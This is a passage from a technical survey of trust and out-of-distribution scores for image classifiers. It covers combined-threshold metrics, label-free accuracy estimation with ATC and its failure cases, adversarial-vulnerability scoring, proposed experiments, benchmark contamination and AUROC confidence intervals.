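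DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. The second metric, *DS-AURC*, is based on the risk-coverage curve. At each level of coverage, it uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk. It counts every accepted OOD input as an error and measures coverage on clean inputs only.

The table compares maximum probability alone with maximum probability plus the most helpful OOD score. DeiT-B is a transformer:

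| Network | OOD inputs | AURC, maximum probability | Lowest DS-AURC | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.203 | 0.196 | 3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Near | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Far | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

A second score helps much more with far-OOD inputs than with near-OOD ones. On ImageNet, the most helpful second score was the Mahalanobis score, although it was slightly worse than maximum probability when used alone. This fits the idea that the two scores detect different failures.

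Two scores can never look worse than one on these metrics, though. One threshold can always be low enough to accept everything, which leaves the other score to work alone, and the metrics choose the best thresholds using the labels of the test data. An engineer has to choose thresholds in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this by choosing them on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applying them to a test set that mixed CIFAR-100 with MNIST. They used ReAct, a score that caps unusually large feature values, for OOD detection:

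| Score | F1 with thresholds chosen in advance | F1 with the best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both scores still worked best, by 1.1 percentage points. But the thresholds did not transfer well, which lowered the combined system's performance by 5.9 points, far more than the second score had added.

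On near-OOD inputs, better training reduced the risk more than adding a second score did. Li, Sha and colleagues propose SURE+, a training recipe that uses blended and distorted images and averages the network's weights over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With maximum probability as the only score, it also lowered DS-AURC on near-OOD data from 0.202 to 0.173, while adding the best second score to the ordinary network lowered it only to 0.196.

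Higher accuracy does not always bring better near-OOD results. CutMix, which trains on images with patches from other images pasted in, raised accuracy slightly, to 77.8%, but worsened near-OOD DS-AURC, which rose to 0.258. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar problem with MixUp and other strong regularisation methods.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Trust scores can also help estimate how often a network is right on a set of new inputs. This differs from finding the network's individual mistakes, because errors in the scores for single inputs can cancel out across the set.

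*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) is a simple method from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It needs labelled validation data from the training distribution and unlabelled new data:

1. Measure the network's error rate on the validation data.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of validation inputs scoring below it equals that error rate.
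3. Predict that the error rate on the new data is the share of new inputs below the same threshold.

If a network has 90% accuracy on validation data, 10% of those inputs fall below the threshold. If 35% of the new inputs fall below it, the predicted accuracy is 65%.

The inputs below the threshold do not have to be the wrong ones. Let $r$ be the share of all new inputs that score below the threshold although the answer is right, and let $w$ be the share that score above it although the answer is wrong. Then

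$$\text{predicted error} - \text{true error} = r - w.$$

On the validation data, the choice of threshold makes $r$ and $w$ equal. The prediction is accurate on new data if they stay equal. Three invented cases, each with 350 of 1,000 new inputs below the threshold, show what happens otherwise:

| New data | Right answers below | Wrong answers above | Predicted accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
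| Errors balance | 100 | 100 | 65% | 65% |
| Many confident errors | 100 | 250 | 65% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar but easy inputs | 300 | 20 | 65% | 93% |

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with several alternatives on many kinds of shift. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. ATC uses entropy here, *average confidence* takes the mean top probability as the predicted accuracy, and *disagreement* is how often two separately trained networks give different answers. Garg and colleagues first calibrated the networks' confidence on validation data:

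| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Digits from other datasets | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| 17 groups of living things, known subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| The same groups, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC had the smallest gap in every row. An error of one to five points is good enough for many decisions, such as whether a network needs retraining. New subgroups were much harder, and on a similar dataset of objects instead of living things, ATC was off by 18.3 points on average.

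### When the prediction fails

ATC fails in some easily constructed cases. For a network with 95% accuracy, the ATC threshold accepts 95% of clean inputs, so it is the same threshold used to compute FPR95. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, maximum probability on a CIFAR-10 network had an FPR95 of 67.5% for house numbers. If that network was right on 95% of clean images, ATC would predict 67.5% accuracy on house numbers, even though every answer is wrong. On the strongest attacks by Hein and colleagues, ATC would predict nearly perfect accuracy.

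The difficulty is not specific to ATC. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the classifier, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if they also determine how the labels depend on the inputs. A medical example illustrates this. In the training data, half of the patients are ill. A network flags 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones, so it flags 60% of all patients and is right about 80% of them. At a new hospital, it flags only 36%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all flagged images look alike and so do all unflagged ones. Two explanations fit:

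- The illness is rarer, but ill and healthy patients look the same as before. Then 10% of the patients are ill, and accuracy is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 72\%$.
- The mix of images has changed, but a given image means the same as before. Then 75% of flagged patients are ill, 87.5% of unflagged ones are healthy, and accuracy is $0.36 \times 0.75 + 0.64 \times 0.875 = 83\%$.

The images at the new hospital are identical in both cases, so no method can choose between 72% and 83% from the images alone. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods of this kind commonly assume the second explanation, that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. The paper studies cases where the population changes and data quality also drops, which can break that assumption.

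Garg and colleagues show a subtler failure in a simple model with two features. The first always indicates the class, and the second usually does, as a green background might usually indicate a cow. ATC estimates accuracy correctly when only the second feature's link to the class changes. It overestimates accuracy if the easiest examples, where the first feature has its clearest values, also disappear.

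In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate a radar detector's performance when background echoes change. They instead measure the distance between the detector's output probabilities and the class proportions in the training labels, and treat a larger distance as a sign of more error. They report that this consistently beat other label-free methods on a public radar dataset. But the method depends on class proportions staying close to those in training. If targets became more common, even a perfect detector would appear to make mistakes.

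Class imbalance causes another problem. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, observe that networks tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single threshold can hide both tendencies. Consider 1,000 invented validation images:

| Predicted class | Images | Below the threshold | Actually wrong |
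|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 60 | 80 |
| Rare | 100 | 30 | 10 |

Both totals are 90, so the threshold looks correct. Suppose new data contain 500 predictions of each class, with the same rates within each class. The threshold predicts about 183 errors, but the true number is about 94. The predicted accuracy is therefore 82% and the true accuracy 91%, even though the network is no better or worse at either class.

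MOVAL fits a separate adjustment for each class and combines several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reportedly reduced estimation error compared with earlier methods by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The method addresses imbalance between classes, but it cannot show which of the hospital's two explanations is true.

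### Trusted and distrusted clean images

Reliability also varies among clean images, and not only between classes. Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, score each image by how easily an attack could change the network's answer. They combine two measurements:

1. They attack the image and use the size of the successful alteration as an estimate of its distance to the decision boundary.
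2. They remove fine detail from the image step by step until the answer changes. If the answer changes early, the network was relying on fine detail, which many attacks alter.

They rescale both measurements to run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the safer end, and take the harmonic mean:

$$T = \frac{2\,\hat{d}\,\hat{F}}{\hat{d} + \hat{F}}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the rescaled distance and $\hat{F}$ is high when the network needs little fine detail. An image with values of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.32, below the ordinary average of 0.5, so a high value on one measurement cannot fully make up for a low value on the other.

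The two measurements capture different things. On CIFAR-10, images at similar distances from the boundary needed very different numbers of attack steps. The need for fine detail also varied by class. Nayak and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks needed an average of 1.06 bands of detail to keep its answer for the least vulnerable class and 9.44 for the most vulnerable. It correctly classified 92.5% of clean images in the least vulnerable class and 48.3% in the most vulnerable.

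A clustering algorithm then sorts the images into a trusted and a distrusted group. The network answers for the trusted group and passes the rest to a person. The table gives the share of distrusted images that the network had actually misclassified, when the distance estimate came from PGD or from DeepFool:

| Network | Distance alone | Fine detail alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained to resist attacks | 23.5%, 32.7% | 29.8% | 35.2%, 36.2% |
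| ResNet-18, ordinary | 8.6%, 11.5% | 11.7% | 12.4%, 13.9% |
| VGG-11, ordinary | 10.2%, 12.2% | 14.3% | 17.6%, 14.6% |

The combined score was best in every comparison, but the network had correctly classified between 64% and 88% of the images that the score marked as untrustworthy. Nayak and colleagues write that the method flags nearly 77% of incorrect predictions on average. That figure cannot be an average of the shares in the table, so it is presumably the share of the network's errors that the method marks as untrustworthy.

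Many of these correct answers may well be fragile, since the score measures how easily an attack could change an answer. Still, a person who checks the distrusted images would spend most of the time confirming correct answers. The size of the distrusted group is also somewhat arbitrary, because the algorithm always forms two clusters and would distrust some images even if the network had classified every image correctly.

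## How trust scores could be studied further

An adversarial image has altered pixels, the alteration targets the network, and the network's answer is usually wrong. If the image's trust score falls, any of these could be the cause. OOD images often combine new classes with a new appearance, so either could explain a lower score. Six experiments could separate these explanations, and most need only public networks and datasets.

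### Random changes of the same size

Researchers could test whether a trust score responds specifically to attacks or to any disturbance by pairing every adversarial image with a randomly altered version of the same original. The random version would change each pixel by the same amount as the attack, but up or down at random. Singh and Mishra found that agreement between the copies of their networks fell for both noisy and adversarial images. They did not match the size of the noise to that of the attack, so their results don't show how much of the drop on adversarial images would also have occurred with random changes of the same size.

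Pixel changes of equal size can have very different effects inside the network. In the earlier calculation, an attack on $n$ pixel values shifts a unit's output by $\epsilon m n$. If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel and the typical shift is about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attack moves the unit about 55 times as far. A second control should therefore use noise strong enough to move the last-layer features as far as the attack does.

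A third control subtracts the attack from the image instead of adding it. The change then has the same size and texture, but it usually makes the network more confident in the correct class. For each kind of change, researchers would measure the AUROC against the clean originals and the fall in each image's own score:

| Changes that lower trust | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four | The score responds to any small disturbance |
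| The attack and the stronger noise | The score depends on how far the features move |
| The attack and the subtracted attack | The score responds to the pattern that attacks leave in an image |
| The attack alone | The score responds to the move towards a wrong answer |

### Swapping the training and OOD data

A score can separate two datasets because one of them is unfamiliar to the network, or because the images in one score lower regardless of what the network was trained on. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training a second network on the OOD dataset and testing it on the original one. If a score depended only on the image, for example on how much of the frame is black, swapping the datasets would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. A score that responds only to unfamiliarity should stay well above 0.5 in both directions. PaTAS's input conformity fell between these two cases when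 digits and clothing were swapped, with an AUROC of 1.000 in one direction and 0.481 in the other.

A study that swaps the training and OOD datasets should use two with the same number of classes and training images, such as MNIST and FashionMNIST. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues swapped CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), with TinyImageNet as a second OOD dataset each time. The average AUROC was 0.907 for the network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.775 for the one trained on CIFAR-100. The second network had to learn ten times as many classes from a tenth as many images per class, so the swap alone does not explain the difference.

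### Crossing familiarity with correctness

Many tests compare clean images, most of which the network classifies correctly, with OOD images that it can only misclassify. A low score for the second group could reflect unfamiliarity or error. Testing all four combinations of the two would show which. Two invented scores illustrate the problem:

| Input | Answer | Average of score A | Average of score B |
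|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Familiar | Wrong | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Unfamiliar | Right | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The usual test compares the first row with the last, where scores A and B look identical. The middle rows show that A tracks familiarity and B tracks correctness. Researchers could report one AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs among the right answers, and another for separating right from wrong answers among the familiar inputs. Unlike a joint metric such as DS-F1, this would measure the two abilities separately.

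The unfamiliar inputs must show known classes. Corrupted images would work, but the network makes more errors on badly damaged ones, so wrong answers would tend to come from stranger-looking images. Comparing right and wrong answers at the same severity of the same corruption would reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that all current approaches struggle when the clean group includes shifted images of known classes. This suggests that many scores react to appearance even when the class is familiar. Crossing the two factors would test this directly.

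### Removing one part of a score

When a score combines several kinds of evidence, researchers can remove one part at a time to see which detects the abnormal inputs. For instance, replacing PaTAS's input opinions with full trust cut its AUROC for corrupted digits from 0.972 to 0.639. Researchers also need to test each part on its own, because if two parts carry the same information, removing either one changes little and both can look useless.

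*CORE* is a good subject for this kind of test because it has only two parts. It splits the features $h$ into a component along the weight vector $w$ of the predicted class and a remainder:

$$h_{\parallel} = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad h_{\perp} = h - h_{\parallel}$$

*CORE* adds the input's energy to the cosine similarity between its remainder $h_{\perp}$ and the average remainder of training images from the predicted class. Before adding them, it converts each to standard deviations from its training average. For example, if $w$ is (1, 0), inputs with features (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same logit for the predicted class. If the average remainder points towards (0, 1), the inputs' similarities to it are 1 and −1, so the second input looks much less familiar.

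According to the paper, the classifier discards the remainder, but this is true only for the predicted class's logit. The other classes' logits and the energy can still depend on the remainder.

The AUROCs below are averages over eight OOD datasets. Swin-B is a larger version of the Swin-T transformer:

| Network | Clean data | Energy alone | Remainder alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.821 |
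| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.867 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.907 |

Energy was the stronger component on CIFAR-100, but the remainder was stronger on ImageNet, so the results of a component test on one network may not hold for another.

The same study compared 16 existing scores on convolutional networks and transformers. It concludes that feature-based scores have the largest performance gap between the two kinds of network. Its ImageNet results support that conclusion for nearest neighbours but not for feature-based scores as a group:

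| Score | Evidence | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Outputs | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | Outputs | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| ASH | Outputs from altered features | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 |

The Mahalanobis score did better on both transformers. ASH, which sets the smaller features to zero and then recomputes the logits, fell the most. *CORE* attributes this fall to ASH's assumption that most features are near zero, which holds in ReLU networks but not in transformers.

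Even the fall for nearest neighbours can also be explained by the small reference set, since the ImageNet tests gave each method only about 1% of the training images, roughly 13 per class. With the full training set, the nearest-neighbour AUROC was 0.795 on ResNet-50 and 0.778 on ViT-B/16, so most of the gap between the two networks disappears. Yahiaoui and colleagues also report much better nearest-neighbour results on a ViT-B/16, at 0.908 for far-OOD and 0.741 for near-OOD images, but they used a different trained copy of the network and fewer OOD datasets. A study of how network design affects trust should therefore keep the clean dataset and the number of reference images fixed.

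### Following the score through the layers

Calculating a score at each layer can show where clean and abnormal inputs begin to separate. The study by Yahiaoui and colleagues does this in part. For each class, their method groups the training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every monitored feature in each cluster. These ranges form a *bounding box*. The method then counts how many of a new input's features lie outside each box for the predicted class, and uses the lowest count as a mistrust score. If a box's ranges are 0 to 2, 1 to 4 and −1 to 1, an input with values of 3, 2 and 5 has a count of 2 for that box.

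They began with the features just before the logits and then added features from earlier convolutional layers. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18:

| Features used | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final features only | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.796 | 0.835 |
| With two convolutional layers | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.775 | 0.880 |
| With four convolutional layers | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.762 | 0.899 |

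Adding earlier layers improved far-OOD detection on both datasets but worsened near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that these layers mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, which near-OOD images share with clean ones. The layers were added cumulatively, so the results do not show how well each would work alone.

A stronger test would change the features at one layer and see whether trust returns. The experimenter runs an adversarial image through the network, replaces some of its features with those of the clean original, and lets the later layers continue from there. The share of lost trust that returns is

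$$R = \frac{S_{\text{mixed}} - S_{\text{altered}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{altered}}}.$$

With scores of 0.9 for the clean image, 0.4 for the altered one and 0.8 for the mixture, $R$ is 0.8.

For a trust score computed from the outputs, replacing some of a layer's features with their values from the clean run would reveal more than replacing all of them. In a network that is a simple chain of layers, replacing all of them would make every later layer match the clean run, so trust would have to return to its clean level. If restoring the tenth of features that changed most brings back most of the trust, and restoring a random tenth does not, those features account for most of the fall. If both bring back about the same amount, the effect is spread across the layer.

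Full replacement is still useful for scores that combine several layers, such as MACS. Restoring everything from the fifth layer on leaves only the first four layers altered, so any remaining loss of trust must come from them.

The experimenter should also record whether the original answer returns. If trust recovers but the answer stays wrong, the score and the answer depend on different features. A mixture can contain combinations of features that no real image produces, which may lower trust on its own. Mixing features from two clean images of the same class would show the size of this effect. The experiment works for adversarial and corrupted images but not for images of a new class, which have no clean original to copy from.

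### Raising attack strength in steps

An average trust score at one attack strength can hide very different outcomes. If one attack gives every image a score of 0.6, and another gives half the images 0.9 and the other half 0.3, both average 0.6. But a threshold of 0.5 accepts every image from the first attack and only half from the second.

Researchers should plot the whole distribution of trust scores at each attack strength, separating successful attacks from failed ones. The histograms by Singh and Mishra are an early example, but they cover only a one-step attack. A fuller study would vary the number of steps and the size of the change, and add an adaptive attack on the score itself. At each setting, it would report the AUROC and the share of successful attacks that score above a threshold set on clean images.

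If trust falls steadily as the attack grows, the score probably responds to the size of the change. If it falls and then recovers, it probably depends on distance from the decision boundary, as maximum probability did in the earlier example. Two peaks in the distribution of scores would suggest that the attack affects some images very differently from others. If one peak contains the failed attacks and the other the successful ones, an average over all images mostly reflects the success rate.

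### Choosing the test data

Even a well-designed experiment can mislead if the test images do not differ from the training data in the intended way. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), separates near-OOD datasets, which differ from the clean data only in their classes, from far-OOD datasets, which also look clearly different. Zhang and colleagues use these main groups:

| Clean data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
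|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | Plants, textures, OpenImage-O |

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found in *In or Out?* (2023) that more than half of the images in some OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. If half of an OOD dataset is in-distribution and scores like clean data, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

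Such contamination can also reverse a ranking of detectors. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would drop to 0.725 on this dataset. A worse detector that responds to the style of the photographs might score 0.85 on both halves and rank higher, although half of that score comes from assigning low trust to familiar objects.

Cleaner datasets are now available. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and its creators checked each image for known objects. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 classes, also selected by hand. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes dataset.

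The way a dataset's images were selected can favour one kind of score. ImageNet-O consists of images that networks tend to misclassify with high confidence, which puts scores based on the network's output, such as energy, at a disadvantage. In *CORE*'s results for ResNet-50, energy had an AUROC of 0.750 on ImageNet-O, compared with 0.953 for a modified Mahalanobis score. On NINCO, energy was slightly ahead, at 0.795 against 0.770.

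Tuning on images that resemble the test data also inflates results. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work, including the papers that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, for using test samples to choose settings. They also acknowledge a fault in the first OpenOOD benchmark, where the OOD images used for training shared classes with those used for testing. A network could therefore learn to recognise the test classes as abnormal, which made the task ordinary classification.

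The newer version uses separate classes for tuning, but some of the images still come from the same sources as the test data. For example, the CIFAR benchmarks tune on 1,000 TinyImageNet images and test on other TinyImageNet classes. A stricter design would tune on all but one source and test on that one, repeating this for each source. This matters because the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.03 on scenes after it was fitted on house numbers.

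Yahiaoui and colleagues' bounding-box study used the benchmark's trained networks and reported near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, so others can compare results directly with theirs. On CIFAR-100, a version of the method that averages the counts over all classes reached a far-OOD AUROC of 0.887, against 0.829 for the best earlier distance score. On near-OOD images, the best version reached 0.803, slightly below the 0.813 of GEN, the entropy-based score.

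They did not use the benchmark's validation data, because they considered their method insensitive to its settings. But they compared layer choices on the same OOD datasets they used for the final results, and far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 varied by up to 0.065 depending on the choice. Their default was not the best option in that comparison, so they did not just pick the highest figure. Testing on OOD datasets that were not part of the comparison would still give a fairer estimate.

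### How large a gain has to be

AUROC varies with the inputs that happen to be in the test set. The Hanley-McNeil formula, a standard approximation from 1982, estimates this sampling error. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_a$ abnormal and $n_c$ clean inputs, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_a-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_a n_c}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

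$Q_1$ estimates the chance that one clean input outscores two abnormal ones, and $Q_2$ the chance that two clean inputs both outscore one abnormal input. The formula includes these terms because pairs that share an input are not independent.

For an AUROC of 0.90 with 200 clean and 200 abnormal inputs, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. Then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 199 \times 0.0082 + 199 \times 0.0426}{40{,}000}} \approx 0.016.$$

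The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about ±0.03. It shrinks slowly as the test grows:

| Inputs in each group | 95% interval around 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.063 |
| 200 | ±0.031 |
| 1,000 | ±0.014 |
| 5,000 | ±0.006 |

If a new score reaches 0.92 on a separate test of the same size, the gain of 0.02 has an interval of about ±0.04, so the new score may not be better. Testing both scores on the same inputs usually narrows this interval, because an unusually hard set of images lowers both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it narrows to ±0.019, which barely excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.5, it is ±0.030. Researchers can estimate the interval directly by repeatedly resampling the test inputs and recalculating the difference between the two scores.

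Choosing the best of several settings on a small test set also tends to overstate its AUROC. If five equally good settings each have an independent standard error of 0.016, the highest AUROC will be about 0.019 too high on average. Settings tested on the same images have correlated errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

*CORE* gives no confidence intervals for its AUROCs, although its score beats the modified Mahalanobis score on ViT-B/16 by only 0.843 to 0.841. Larger test sets would reduce sampling error, but results can also vary between networks trained from different random starting points. The choice of OOD dataset often matters far more than sampling error. On ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis score's AUROC ranged from 0.462 on SSB-hard to 0.911 on textures.

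### What researchers propose next

Ouattara and colleagues want to extend PaTAS to transformers. This would require new rules, because attention layers use the input itself to calculate how strongly to combine its parts, while PaTAS attaches its opinions to fixed, trained weights. They also propose using better evidence about inputs, including estimates that remain reliable when some of the training data is poisoned. One idea is to add an opinion based on Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, since these scores detected digits among clothing when pixel conformity failed. Swapping the datasets again would test whether this works in both directions.

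They also plan to measure how errors in the supplied opinions affect the result, check whether opinions on individual weights are accurate, and prove limits on the damage a given amount of poisoning can do. The check on individual weights is especially important because gradient size is an indirect measure of whether a weight is reliable.

Singh and Mishra suggest drawing weights from other distributions and removing very small trust intervals to save time and memory. They also propose applying the intervals to regression, where a network predicts a number, and to segmentation. Yahiaoui and colleagues say their bounding boxes could be extended to regression too, using one set of boxes for all the training data instead of separate sets for each class. They also suggest giving more weight to features that matter more to the prediction.

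The trust-interval score would have to be changed for regression, because it measures agreement using class probabilities. The spread of the predicted numbers could replace that measure. Since regression errors vary in size, researchers would also have to test whether lower trust goes with larger errors.

In segmentation, one image can contain both familiar and unfamiliar regions, and each pixel needs its own trust score. A test with 200 images may contain millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so entering the pixel count into the Hanley-McNeil formula would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Resampling whole images would give a more realistic interval.
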